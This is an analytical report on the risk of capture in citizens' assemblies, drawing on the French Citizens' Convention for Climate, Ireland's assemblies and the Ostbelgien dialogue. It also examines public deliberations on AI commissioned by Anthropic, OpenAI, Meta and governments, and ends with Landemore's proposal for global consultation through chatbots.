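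Speaking time was unequal too. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) reports that an official from the ecology ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole convention, while a speaker from a think tank that wants the economy to shrink had five. Many speakers agreed with one another or kept quiet about their differences, which gave members the impression there was no political choice to make. Courant later co-authored the more favourable article by Giraudet and colleagues, so the two accounts probably differ more in emphasis than in facts.

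The five groups also worked mostly apart. Within each group, tables of about five members drafted measures and then presented them briefly to the other 25. Dividing the work meant that far fewer people spent far more time on each proposal. That makes steering easier, since anyone who won over one table could hope that the rest of the convention would trust its work. Members did trust the other groups, rating their confidence in them at 7.8 out of 10 on average in the last session.

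### Votes on whole blocks of proposals

At the final session, members voted on 150 proposals sorted into 44 blocks, each containing one to 13 proposals. They approved 43 blocks, nearly all with at least 85 per cent support.

Voting by block can hide opposition. For example, if 90 of 150 members disliked one proposal in a block of ten, it would lose a separate vote by 90 to 60. But if those 90 wanted the other nine proposals enough to accept it, the block could pass unanimously. The convention's members were able to amend proposals before the final vote, but Pech and Pisani-Ferry mention in a footnote that the rules didn't allow amendments that deleted a whole proposal. The only proposal the convention rejected, a 28-hour working week, was in a block of its own.

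Members learned the voting rules only a few hours before the vote, and many objected to the blocks. *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), an earlier paper on the observers' work, says the emphasis on consensus left "little room for expressing dissent". The organisers explain the high scores more charitably, saying a yes vote could mean "parliament should look at this" or "I trust the group that wrote it". If so, the scores are poor evidence of informed agreement, though they aren't evidence of manipulation either.

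### Why the observers still think the members were free

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the organisers had a strong influence on the convention but that its members remained responsible for the result. They give examples from each stage:

- Members changed the agenda by dropping the carbon tax. They also opposed a separate group on cross-cutting issues, which the committee then closed.
- Some proposals differed from what most experts had suggested, such as lower speed limits. Others went beyond the mandate, such as making "ecocide", or severe environmental destruction, a crime.
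- Leading figures on the committee and among the guarantors wanted referendums, but members refused to send their technical proposals to one, by majorities of 60 to 80 per cent.

Some of the observers have since defended the members' independence more strongly, arguing that members acted as lawmakers, with "citizens on top, experts on tap". When the head of the Paris airports lectured the convention on the history of the climate, a member cut in to ask what it would take to reduce short flights. The housing group read a 34-page text that experts had written from its ideas, noticed fines and bans it hadn't discussed, and had the experts correct it. Members also rejected only five of the 95 legal texts they reviewed, which could mean that the lawyers had drafted faithfully or that members found the drafts hard to judge.

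All this shows that members could resist steering they noticed, but it shows much less about options that nobody presented to them. They could reject the carbon tax because the committee had raised it, but they had no similar occasion to object to the lack of a group on nuclear power. The survey evidence is also limited, since only about 65 members answered the questionnaire in the last session, and disappointed members may have been less likely to respond.

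The same observers concede some serious risks. Members had to trust the lawyers about which ideas could become law. The governance committee met in private, and the researchers couldn't attend.

The most suspicious episode involves the convention's host, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory body that represents unions, employers and associations. In its final report, the convention recommended giving the council a new role in citizen participation, although this had no direct connection with cutting emissions. Macron had talked of replacing the council, so it had a strong interest in hosting the convention successfully. Its people held seven of the committee's 15 permanent seats.

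The council had a motive and access. But nobody has shown who suggested the recommendation, and a council that listened to more citizens might benefit the public. The case therefore doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for either deliberate action or harm. The council's people also didn't always get their way, since the rest of the committee outvoted them when they opposed letting members vote on the legal texts.

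### Broad and narrow remits

*Setting the agenda for climate assemblies* (Pfeffer, 2024) divides agenda-setting into three decisions: the general subject, the framing (including the wording of the question), and the sub-topics that members may discuss. Pfeffer drew ten principles from interviews with 14 people who had commissioned, run, advised or studied such assemblies.

How a government frames an assembly's question can settle part of the answer. A government might ask which mix of power sources would give consumers the lowest prices, but that question is for engineers and economists, and it assumes that price matters most. If the government asks how to balance price against fairness and emissions, members can decide how much each matters.

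Pfeffer's interviewees disagreed about how broad an assembly's remit should be. Finland's government gave its assembly a narrow remit, asking members to assess 14 policies that the government had drafted. A narrow remit gives members time to study each policy and gives the government answers it can use, but members can't easily ask for something different. France's broad remit allowed unexpected proposals such as the one on ecocide, but it also produced a very long list of proposals and forced members to divide the work. British officials doubted some of their climate assembly's recommendations because only a small group of members had worked on each one.

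Long lists of recommendations also make it easier for a government to pick the ones it likes. People will probably notice if it ignores one awkward recommendation out of ten, but they may not notice one out of 100. A commissioner can therefore steer the outcome under either kind of remit, by excluding unwelcome options from a narrow one at the start or by dropping unwelcome recommendations after a broad one.

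Who sets an assembly's agenda has varied. In Scotland, a group of politicians, officials, scientists, participation experts and representatives of interest groups set the question. In Denmark, assembly members helped shape the agenda, and in Belgium's German-speaking region, citizens set it. Pfeffer doesn't try to settle who should decide, but doubts that governments will choose agendas that challenge them.

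The study explains how agenda-setting works but doesn't measure its effects. It reports the beliefs of 14 practitioners, all from one professional network. Only two of them mainly wanted assemblies to challenge existing policy, so a group with more activists might have judged narrow remits more harshly.

### What France did with the proposals

A week after the final session, Macron accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected lower motorway speed limits, a 4 per cent tax on dividends, and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Despite the promise of "no filter", the government reworked the proposals before sending a bill to parliament.

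Estimates of how many of the convention's proposals France adopted vary by source. The news site Natura Sciences reported the government's figures in early 2021, shortly before parliament debated the bill. Courant made a count a few months later. The most recent figures come from *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), a briefing that the London School of Economics (LSE) summarises.

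| Count | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Government, in Natura Sciences | Early 2021 | 75 measures carried out and 71 under way |
| Courant | June 2021 | 10% accepted unchanged, 37% modified, 53% rejected |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | 2025 | 20% implemented, 51% implemented in modified form |

The government's two figures add up to 146, the number of proposals Macron had accepted, because it counted some measures as "under way". Courant counted what was in the bill and in direct government decisions at the time, while the 2025 study covered four more years of policy. The difference between their results suggests that early verdicts of failure were too harsh, unless the two studies defined "modified" very differently.

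A count of modified measures includes both sensible corrections and changes that remove most of a proposal's effect. For example, members wanted a carbon score for all consumer products and services, but the consultancy Carbone 4 found that the bill offered a trial that could last up to five years.

Adoption may not last, either. The OECD's *Supporting climate change mitigation and adaptation* reports that France suspended support for deep home renovations in mid-2025 and for all renovations in early 2026, until it had passed a budget. Home renovation was one of the convention's main subjects.

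When members met again in February 2021, they rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Around 20 of them seem to have given zero on principle, since they gave zero on many individual measures regardless of how closely the government had followed them.

### Why selective adoption doesn't prove capture

Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favored recommendations that used incentives over those that used regulation. Many businesses would have the same preference, and Courant says lobbyists took part in the negotiations that weakened the proposals. But a government that had just faced months of protests over a fuel tax had its own reasons to avoid telling people what to do, so either lobbying or the protests could explain the pattern.

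Macron's three rejections are not good evidence of capture, because he announced them and gave reasons. For instance, he said the dividend tax would harm France's competitiveness. Shareholders benefited when he rejected the tax, but an elected president may sincerely hold that view, and voters could judge him on it.

Popular proposals that hurt a particular industry make better test cases. In a survey that Pech and Pisani-Ferry cite, 71 per cent of French people said they would vote to ban advertising for polluting products. According to Courant, the bill left the ban out. Fear of voters doesn't explain the omission well, so it would be worth finding out who lobbied against the ban and what ministers did in response. Galván Labrador and Zografos (2024), in *Empowerment and disempowerment in climate assemblies*, note that researchers know little about how such proposals get diluted.

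The government was also more likely to adopt detailed recommendations, because officials can act more easily on a precise text. This is not capture in itself, but members needed experts and lawyers to write in that much detail. An assembly that wants its work adopted therefore has a reason to accept more of the help that could be used to steer it.

Adoption doesn't prove independence either, because a government may adopt what it already planned to do. The French convention at least partly answers this concern, since several of its recommendations were not part of the established political debate before it met.

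### Ireland's assemblies

Ireland has held a Constitutional Convention and five citizens' assemblies since 2012, covering 18 topics in total. Parliament approves each assembly's questions in a resolution, but governments and party bargaining largely determine what goes into it. *Gatekeepers or Guardians* (Saintraint, 2026) reports that abortion got onto the agenda in 2016 because an independent member of parliament made it a condition for supporting a minority government. The change of subject also changed the membership, from a mix of politicians and randomly selected citizens in the Constitutional Convention to only citizens in the assembly that discussed abortion.

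The assembly of 2016 to 2018 differed from the French convention in almost every choice that matters for capture:

| | France, 2019–20 | Ireland, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | One broad target from the prime minister | Five separate topics from parliament |
| Leadership | Committee of 17 | A judge as chair, supported by a secretariat |
| Order of work | Five groups at the same time | Whole assembly, one topic at a time |
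| Drafting | Members, with experts and lawyers | Members and the chair |
| Promise | To pass proposals on "without filter" | To respond to every recommendation |

In Ireland every member heard the same evidence, so winning over one table would have achieved little, and the chair was a more obvious target. The prime minister appoints the chair and the secretary, a civil servant, and the two share the main decisions. In the 2016–18 assembly, according to Pech and Pisani-Ferry, the chair also helped to draft the proposals by interpreting what members wanted, and both she and the members had to agree to the final text. A steering group that included elected members of the assembly met monthly and approved the speakers, which limited her control over the briefing.

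Saintraint reports that some critics think Irish chairs influence the results through their choice of experts, and that others blame civil servants for repeating the same format. The OECD advises that a team at arm's length from the commissioner should run an assembly, and Ireland's arrangement is hard to reconcile with that. Officials reply that the public already trusts them to run other important institutions. Hiring a private operator would also be difficult, because Ireland has few specialists and using British contractors is politically sensitive. None of this shows that a chair or official has steered an assembly for a faction's benefit.

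Several safeguards improved over the decade, often because chairs and secretaries negotiated for them. Civil servants took over the random selection from outside contractors and made it more rigorous. They widened the draw from citizens to all residents when the topic wasn't constitutional. Members began to receive payment, and organisers published more about their decisions. They also added site visits and a second advisory group of people with personal experience of the subject. Saintraint thinks the lack of a fixed legal framework may have made these changes easier.

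Referendums make uptake easier to judge in Ireland than in France. By the time Giraudet and colleagues wrote, three referendums had followed Irish assemblies, and voters had backed the assembly's recommendation in two of them. A referendum gives the final decision to voters rather than to a ministry that might be captured, but the government must first agree to hold one. The 2016–18 government promised to respond to every recommendation, but to set a referendum date only for those it accepted.

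The government also decides whether an assembly meets. No law allows citizens or an independent body to start one, and by January 2026 the current government had not convened any. The government can therefore keep a difficult subject away from an assembly without having to influence the chair, the experts or the members.

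## Interviews with organisers and members: what insiders report

Unlike Ireland, the German-speaking region of Belgium (Ostbelgien) is required by law to hold citizens' assemblies, and it lets former members choose most of the subjects. Its parliament, which legislates on matters such as health and education, set up this permanent citizens' dialogue in February 2019. The designers tried to protect it from capture, and interviews with insiders show how those protections have worked.

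### How the Ostbelgien dialogue works

Junius describes three bodies that share the work:

- The council consists of 24 former assembly members drawn by lot. In the original design they serve for 18 months, and eight of them leave every six months. They set each assembly's question by a two-thirds majority, appoint the moderator and the experts, and follow up the recommendations.
- Each assembly has 25 to 50 members drawn by lot. A recommendation needs consensus or a four-fifths majority, and parliament also receives minority opinions.
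- The secretariat is a small team of parliamentary civil servants who handle money and logistics. The council oversees them, and they have an advisory vote at its meetings.

Belgium's constitution reserves lawmaking for parliament and government, so the assemblies can only advise. But parliament must discuss the recommendations with the members who wrote them and publicly justify rejecting any of them.

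The council's choice of subjects is restricted. The official call for topics, Permanenter Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien's *Themenaufruf*, covers problems within the region's powers and excludes yes-or-no questions. The dialogue therefore can't do the narrow oversight work that Bagg recommends.

Parliament has also taken back part of the agenda. *Das Ostbelgien-Modell* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the first five years, reports that at least one topic per parliamentary term must now come from parliament's presidium, where all the parties set the parliamentary agenda. The law now provides for five assemblies per term, so at least one in five will have a topic from the presidium. The regional journalist Pesch reports that every party supported the changes and that the council will be able to choose from three proposals. Velghe and colleagues think the change could let citizens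 speak earlier on planned decisions, but advise watching how much control parliament gains. They were the dialogue's official scientific observers, and one of them, Min Reuchamps, had helped to design it.

### The secretariat's unplanned power

Junius interviewed 17 people between March and May 2023: two designers, four council members, ten assembly members and one parliamentary official. None reported deliberate capture. Junius studied how vulnerable the dialogue seemed to insiders, not how often anyone had captured it, so the interviews are most useful for identifying where a faction could act.

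The designers gave the council control of the agenda because they thought the stage before citizens meet was especially easy to manipulate. In practice, council members often followed the secretariat, whose staff had organised several assemblies. One member said the new setting could feel overwhelming and that making important decisions there didn't come naturally. Another praised the staff for always asking the council's opinion, although their role was supposed to be to assist the council. The official admitted to being uncomfortable with "how much subtle power we hold" and was glad that the secretariat also answered to parliament.

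The council formally chose the experts too, but the secretariat drew up the lists and the council had always accepted them. The lists may have been good, but approving a list is a weak check on whoever writes it. If the secretariat knew of 20 suitable experts and proposed eight, the council could question those eight but might never hear of the other 12. One council member said it could be very difficult to find out if the secretariat manipulated the selection, and that much of the process relied on trust. The council met once a month for a small payment, and the same member didn't want to do most of the work.

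The secretariat struggled to find experts at all. It mostly used people from Germany, who had no stake in Ostbelgien, and hoped the moderator would make up for any bias. Using outsiders is a sensible protection against local interests, but a weaker one against a company or profession active in both countries.

The council also asked the secretariat to monitor what happened to the recommendations, a task one member called a full-time job. The monitoring can last more than a year. The sixth assembly's recommendations, on teaching emotional skills in schools, arrived in November 2024, but the full parliament didn't adopt the final report until March 2026, according to the timeline in the Parliament of the German-speaking Community's *Ausschuss II*.

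A team created to handle logistics therefore helped decide the agenda, the briefing, the choice of moderator and the follow-up. A faction that won over a few civil servants would have most of the ways to capture the council open to it. The council handed over this power willingly because its members were short of time and experience, and nobody seems to have sought it for a faction. The same could easily happen in any permanent assembly that pairs part-time members with full-time staff.

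### A moderator the members rejected

The dialogue used a single moderator, a private consultant. Assembly members and academic observers complained that the first moderator steered too much and wasn't neutral enough. The secretariat called a meeting to hear all sides, and the dialogue then replaced him. Junius takes this as evidence that separate bodies can keep one another in check.

This episode is good evidence that members can get rid of a moderator whose steering they notice. But the members Junius interviewed described the problem as a poor match with the group, not as possible corruption. One member thought that even subtle manipulation could completely change the outcome and would be very hard to identify. The secretariat also organised the meeting that led to the moderator's replacement, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if the secretariat were steering.

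Members were less worried about one another. One argued that if a faction corrupted a few of them, the rest would balance them out, because everyone had an equal say. That is less reassuring where a recommendation needs a four-fifths majority, because six members of a 25-person assembly can block one. The council can ask parliament's governing bureau to exclude a member who has a conflict of interest, but it had never done so.

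The sample also limits what these interviews can show. Junius recruited whoever was available, and 13 of the 17 had a university or college education. People who agree to talk about an assembly for an hour or more probably liked it better than those who stopped taking part.

### Who keeps watch after the final vote

Assembly members are supposed to present their recommendations to parliament, but many had no energy left for another meeting. The few who still took part were mostly older, highly educated men. Quotas had balanced the assembly by age, gender and social position, but they didn't apply to the members who spoke for it when politicians decided what to adopt. A faction that wanted to weaken a recommendation would have fewer people to persuade, with a narrower range of experience than the full assembly.

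Some interviewees didn't think politicians needed watching. One council member said that local politicians were "people like you and me" and knew better which recommendations could work. Most politicians in the region have other jobs, which may explain some of this trust. The officials who carry out the recommendations complained that they had too many to implement and had to guess what members had meant, which left them making political choices.

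Foreign media had covered the dialogue's launch, but Junius found that even the regional press rarely reported on the recommendations. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model* cites research from April 2020 that found only half of the region's people knew the dialogue existed. The regional broadcaster BRF did report on parliament's debate about the assembly on integrating migrants, including an argument from the governing side that not every recommendation could be carried out exactly as written.

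Low visibility makes an assembly easier to ignore, whether or not a faction is involved. In Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Mini-publics and the public*, a researcher who studied Climate Assembly UK recalls civil servants saying they wouldn't act on its recommendations because it was too easy not to.

Formal follow-up in Ostbelgien has improved since the interviews. According to Velghe and colleagues, council members now meet ministers and committee chairs regularly and receive formal invitations to committee sessions, whereas the original law provided only for written updates. They also found that members had learned to explain the reasons for their recommendations more fully, after politicians dismissed early ones as too vague. Officials should therefore have to guess less about what the recommendations mean. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) credits the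 dialogue with giving the public continuing influence over decisions. Neither source tests whether the new meetings have made the council less dependent on the secretariat.

### Practitioners who depend on commissioners

The Ostbelgien interviews are mostly about what could happen. Professional organisers describe attempts at steering that they say did happen. Parry (2024), in *Holding this space*, draws on interviews with 25 practitioners and advocates, most of whom commissioners had paid to design or run assemblies. They reported the following:

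- A commissioner feared that a citizens' jury would answer no after six days of work, and pressed the practitioner to deliver a "maybe". She refused.
- Commissioners tried to change final reports that members had written. One threatened to withhold payment until the contractors gave in.
- Commissioners asked practitioners or members to sign non-disclosure agreements.
- Interest groups tried to influence members directly.
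- In two assemblies, the lottery happened to select people with vested interests, who then tried to undermine the discussion from within.
- A junior official was enthusiastic about an assembly that more senior colleagues wanted to fail.

Arguments over experts and briefing materials were more common, and most practitioners thought they could resolve them. Other pressure was harder to recognise. A commissioner can keep awkward subjects out of the discussion without banning them, by allowing so little time that moderators postpone them and never return to them. One interviewee described a climate assembly that closed down any discussion of whether the economy should keep growing.

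These accounts come closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's requirement of deliberate action than anything from Ostbelgien. But a commissioner who wants a "maybe" may be protecting a faction, a minister's reputation or a project it sincerely believes in, and the interviews don't show which. Parry also removed names and places to protect the interviewees, so readers can't check the commissioner's side of any story.

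Practitioners try to avoid trouble before they sign a contract. They ask how much time and money they will have and what the commissioner will do with the recommendations, and some define everyone's role in contracts or codes of conduct. One declined to run an assembly during an election campaign because the commissioner seemed to want it for publicity. Once the work begins, they rely mainly on their reputation. A few threatened to leave, but only one walked out of an active contract, after the commissioner insisted on a method that didn't suit the community or the issue.

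Parry concludes that practitioners can and do push back, contrary to earlier research that treated their democratic ideals as largely a performance. The interviews support the claim that they can, at least for experienced people who can afford to lose a client. They are weaker evidence of how often practitioners resist, because someone who gave in has little reason to say so. If one practitioner in ten had steered an assembly for a commissioner, a random sample of 25 would include at least one of them about 93 times in 100, but the interviewer would find out only if that person admitted it. The actual sample wasn't random, because the researchers recruited people they knew and others whom those people suggested, and it overrepresented Europe and Australia.

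A larger study from the same research project gives a less heroic picture. Parry and Nicole Curato interviewed 62 people who had commissioned, designed, run, evaluated or promoted assemblies, and launched their report in February 2025. The interviews in the two studies probably overlap, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Curato, in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, groups the dangers into five areas:

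- economic pressure on the organisations that run assemblies;
- excessive control by commissioners, for example over the remit or the experts;
- standard designs that organisers apply without regard to local conditions;
- poor governance, including opaque decisions about who drafts the report;
- unclear effects on policy.

The economic pressure matters most here because it undermines the main defence in Parry's account, the practitioner's threat to leave. Some interviewees felt they had to accept projects with too little time or a predetermined outcome, because refusing could have endangered their organisation's finances. If the commissioner knows that a practitioner can't afford to leave, the threat carries little weight.

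The interviewees had tried or were considering several remedies. Assemblies could give members more say over the agenda and the experts. Practitioners could be more open about failures and agree on clearer ethical guidelines. Governments could set up independent oversight bodies and give assemblies a fixed place in the political system. Ostbelgien already has some of these measures. Its council had the right to choose experts but accepted every list it received, which suggests that formal rights aren't enough.

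### Whether members would notice

Practitioners and members disagree about how well members can protect an assembly. Some practitioners told Parry that members easily recognise attempts to steer them, and that they resist and report those attempts. One said members soon defend the process better than the organisers do. But members in Ostbelgien doubted that they would spot a subtle attempt.

The two accounts are compatible, because practitioners hear only about the attempts at influence that members notice. Members of the French convention likewise resisted open pressure, but skilled manipulation would leave members satisfied, so they would not complain about it in interviews.

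Well-meaning moderators create a similar difficulty. Several practitioners rejected neutrality as an ideal, and one told Parry, "I am not neutral about power in the room." They meant that they helped people from marginalised backgrounds to be heard and made space to discuss inequality. This may well make a discussion fairer, but it involves the same discretion that a captured moderator would use, and members have to trust the moderator's judgement about who needs help. Parry acknowledges the problem, noting that practitioners' work is unregulated and that they are mostly unaccountable for decisions they make in the moment.

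### Five views on who should protect assemblies

People in the field don't agree on how to make practitioners and commissioners more accountable. Parry, Curato and Dryzek (2024), in *Governance of Deliberative Mini-Publics*, studied their opinions with Q methodology, in which people rank a set of statements and researchers look for groups who rank them alike. The method can show which viewpoints exist, but not how many people hold each one. The researchers' own summary, *How should deliberative mini-publics be governed?*, describes five:

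| Viewpoint | What should protect an assembly | Attitude to government |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-Bound Professionalism | Common standards and best practice | Work with policymakers, who can be persuaded to follow the rules |
| Professional Autonomy | An alliance of practitioners, academics and the public | Keep more distance |
| Structural Constraints | Control by the members, not professionals | Confront inequalities of power |
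| Against Uniformity | Arrangements that suit each place | Build closer partnerships |
| Community Context | The needs of the community | Put the community, not established powers, at the centre |

The viewpoints differ partly on whether the commissioner is a partner or a threat. When the commissioner threatened to withhold payment until contractors changed the members' report, a supporter of Rule-Bound Professionalism might have shown it a code of conduct and expected it to back down. A supporter of Professional Autonomy would have wanted other practitioners to back the contractors, so that the commissioner couldn't hire more obliging ones. A supporter of Structural Constraints would say the contractors should never have had the power to change the report.

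Practitioners also disagree about common standards. A written standard would probably help new practitioners most, because they could point to it when they have no reputation to bargain with. Outsiders could also check a commissioner's conduct against it. But supporters of the Against Uniformity viewpoint fear that any worldwide standard would copy the political habits of richer countries and damage assemblies elsewhere. Parry and colleagues found some emerging consensus across the five viewpoints, but not on what the field would gain or lose by adopting common standards.

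## Public deliberations on AI: who set the question, chose the people and used the result

AI companies have commissioned several public deliberations on their own products. That conflict of interest is a good reason to examine each deliberation closely, but it doesn't show that anyone steered them.

In a conversation published by Taiwan's digital ministry, moda, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Audrey Tang that the company was considering how far a broader group of people could decide AI policy questions. He also asked where such methods fail. Tang's answer included assemblies of randomly selected people. Most of what the companies then tried was closer to a survey than to an assembly.

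### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had about 1,000 Americans write an alternative one in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI.

A survey company recruited the participants without a civic lottery, but matched them to American adults on age, gender, income and region, so the sample resembled a lottery-selected panel. According to Anthropic, the organisers also screened for some familiarity with AI, because trial runs had produced many off-topic statements. The reason was sensible, but this eligibility filter probably excluded some people who avoid AI because they distrust it.

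Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They used Polis, a program that groups people by how they vote. They didn't meet, hear experts or discuss anything. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, an average of fewer than 40 each, so a typical participant judged only a small fraction of the others' statements.

The organisers wrote the opening statements and removed submissions they considered hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible. The last two categories gave them the most room to steer the result. For example, a participant might have written that outside inspectors should approve every model before release. A chatbot can't be trained to follow that principle, because it is addressed to the company, so a moderator could remove it in good faith. Removing every such statement would leave the public's constitution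 with no demands on the company. The agenda had already excluded those demands, since it covered the model's behaviour and not Anthropic's.

Polis also affected which statements survived. Its measure of consensus multiplies the levels of support in each opinion group. Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200:

| Statement | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Support overall | Consensus score |
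|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.48 |
| B | 72% | 72% | 72% | 0.52 |

Statement B ranks higher although fewer people support it. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also lets a small, like-minded group keep a popular principle out.

Anthropic then turned the leading statements into principles and trained one model on them and another on its own constitution. According to Landemore's August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the model trained on the public's principles gave less biased answers in some areas. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but it published the public's constitution, so outsiders can at least see how it differs from Anthropic's.

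Little of this reached the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the exercise. Anthropic, which had commissioned the exercise, chose that one principle from dozens. But a company protecting its profits would have had little reason to object to most of the others, since they also described a helpful and fair chatbot. The exercise looks more like an experiment with little follow-through than a captured decision.

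Anthropic hasn't repeated it for the documents that matter most. A small internal team wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. The exercise's nearest successor was a set of interviews in 2025, in which an AI system asked nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. This open consultation of customers can show Anthropic what its users want, but people who don't use Claude couldn't take part.

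### OpenAI's grants and its survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI's first large effort, the Democratic Inputs to AI programme announced in 2023, gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to design and build prototypes for consulting the public. OpenAI chose the teams from nearly 1,000 applicants. The teams differed in how they recruited and briefed participants, so no single description of who took part fits the whole programme. OpenAI said from the start that the results wouldn't bind it.

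Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it "never amounted to anything close" to what OpenAI's reach could support. Her criticism is useful evidence because an adviser has some reason to defend a project she worked on. But she is criticising the programme's lack of ambition, and doesn't accuse the company of rigging anything.

OpenAI also worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) on a survey of about 1,000 people chosen to be statistically representative of Americans. In another conversation published by moda, Tang said the main message was that people didn't want OpenAI alone adjusting a single set of values for everyone, out of public view. Tang was speaking before the report was finished and belonged to the team behind the project, as CIP's *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* shows. Still, a captured survey would be unlikely to find that users want more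 control over the company. The project also let anyone propose topics for later exercises, which gave people outside the companies a little influence over the agenda.

The 2025 consultation dealt more directly with how the product behaves. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible model answers to sensitive requests, then compared their rankings with the Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and postponed or declined other changes.

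Participants ranked answers that somebody else had written. If those answers all followed the same basic policy, the rankings could only show preferences about tone and detail. High agreement with the Model Spec is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the answers were. Participants also didn't deliberate, so the results reflect their first impressions.

The consultation at least produced changes that outsiders could compare with its results. OpenAI's decision to postpone or decline the other proposed changes may have been self-interested or prudent, and the decision alone doesn't show which.

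### Meta's forums

Meta, which owns Facebook, used deliberative polls. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss harassment in Meta's virtual reality platform. Two further forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had more than 1,000 participants.

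These exercises involved more discussion than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and Meta had less control over the method because a university was involved. Participants came from samples meant to reflect each country's population. The first forum averaged about 200 people in each of 32 countries, which is enough to detect large national differences but leaves a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in each country.

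Meta set the agenda. According to Landemore, the AI forums covered subjects such as whether chatbots should be open with users, how they should handle cultural differences and how long companies should keep data. Those are reasonable questions for a company designing a chatbot, but Meta could answer them in almost any way without giving up the product. Participants couldn't add a recommendation that Meta delay a release or submit to an outside regulator.

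Meta's use of the results is harder to follow than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Anyone can compare the text of Anthropic's public constitution and of OpenAI's changes with what participants said. But a poll result such as "70 per cent support this" can influence a product decision without leaving any trace, or the company can quote it to support a decision it had already made. Landemore asks Meta to turn its "one-off pilots" into a standing institution.

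### What a conflict of interest can show

None of the company exercises meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Nobody has shown that a company shifted the result away from what participants wanted, let alone that it did so deliberately and harmed the public. The companies used their control over the agenda to ask narrow questions and kept the right to ignore the answers, but an honest company testing a new method might do the same.

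*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a framework, the Democracy Levels, for evaluating attempts to make decisions about AI more democratic. It is useful here because it separates how well an exercise ran from how much power it transferred. All three companies gave people a way to express preferences without giving them a decision to make.

Conflicts of interest also affect the people who propose alternatives. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) disclosed Landemore's advisory role at OpenAI and support from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Tang is a senior research fellow at the Collective Intelligence Project, which has worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't seem to have made them less critical of the companies. In an article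 for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders, Landemore discussed the companies' conflicts of interest and the idea of a global citizens' assembly replacing or joining OpenAI's appointed board members.

### Assemblies run by governments

Governments have less direct interest in how a chatbot answers because they don't usually sell chatbots. They do have other interests, such as cheaper services or good relations with the technology industry.

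The civic assembly in Snohomish County met over three weekends in 2026. Its 40 members considered more than 50 proposals on how local government should use AI, approved 35 and rejected at least 16. Members of France's climate convention approved 43 of 44 blocks of proposals. The higher rejection rate in Snohomish is a better sign that members were judging proposals one by one, though the comparison is rough because the French voted on whole blocks.

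The county also asked about something it had the power to decide. It can choose whether its staff use AI to answer residents' letters, but it could do little with a recommendation on how companies train their models.

Belgium's citizens' panel on AI had a wider subject and less influence over it. Sixty people drawn by lot met over three weekends in early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. EU negotiators had already reached a political agreement on the AI Act, the union's main law on the subject, in December 2023. The panel therefore met too late for most changes to the law itself, but it could still influence how governments applied the law and what they did next. Presidencies rotate on a fixed calendar, which is enough to explain the timing without supposing that a faction arranged it.

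Brussels held its own assembly, on digital policy, in autumn 2026. It is too recent for a fair judgement of uptake.

Exercises without a lottery can have more effect. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes a 2025 project for the UK's Department for Education in which teachers used a toolkit to run classroom discussions about AI. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and the department changed its standards for AI in schools. Davies works for Connected by Data, the British non-profit that lists the project as its own, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence. But the result is plausible because the department wanted an answer to a practical question and could act on it.

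The table compares these exercises by capture route. Briefing and moderation share a column because several exercises had little of either. The last row is a proposal Landemore made in August 2026.

| Exercise | Eligibility | Agenda | Briefing and moderation | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Survey sample with some familiarity with AI | How a model should behave; organisers wrote the opening statements | No meetings; organisers removed some statements | A test model, then one principle in Claude 3 |
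| OpenAI, 2025 | International survey sample | Ranking answers that participants hadn't written | No meetings | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Meta, 2022–24 | Samples from several countries | Meta's topics and a fixed questionnaire | Small online groups, run with Stanford | Left to Meta |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot | AI, after the EU had agreed its main law | Three weekends | Messages to governments |
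| Snohomish County, 2026 | 40 residents drawn by lot | How local government should use AI | Three weekends | 35 recommendations to the county |
| Landemore's platform consultation | Users of AI products | What AI is for and who should govern it | AI models question people and merge their answers | A statement with moral force only |

The companies kept most control over the agenda and uptake, so replacing Anthropic's survey sample with a properly drawn panel would have changed little.

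### Consulting the world through chatbots

Landemore's proposal relies on AI companies because they can reach people quickly. OpenAI passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers. She proposes three tiers:

1. AI models would ask people around the world what they want the technology to do and what it should never do. Within months, this would produce a short draft constitution for AI, with results for each region.
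2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, in groups moderated by AI, and correct it.
3. Countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly convened by the UN would then ratify, amend or replace the draft.

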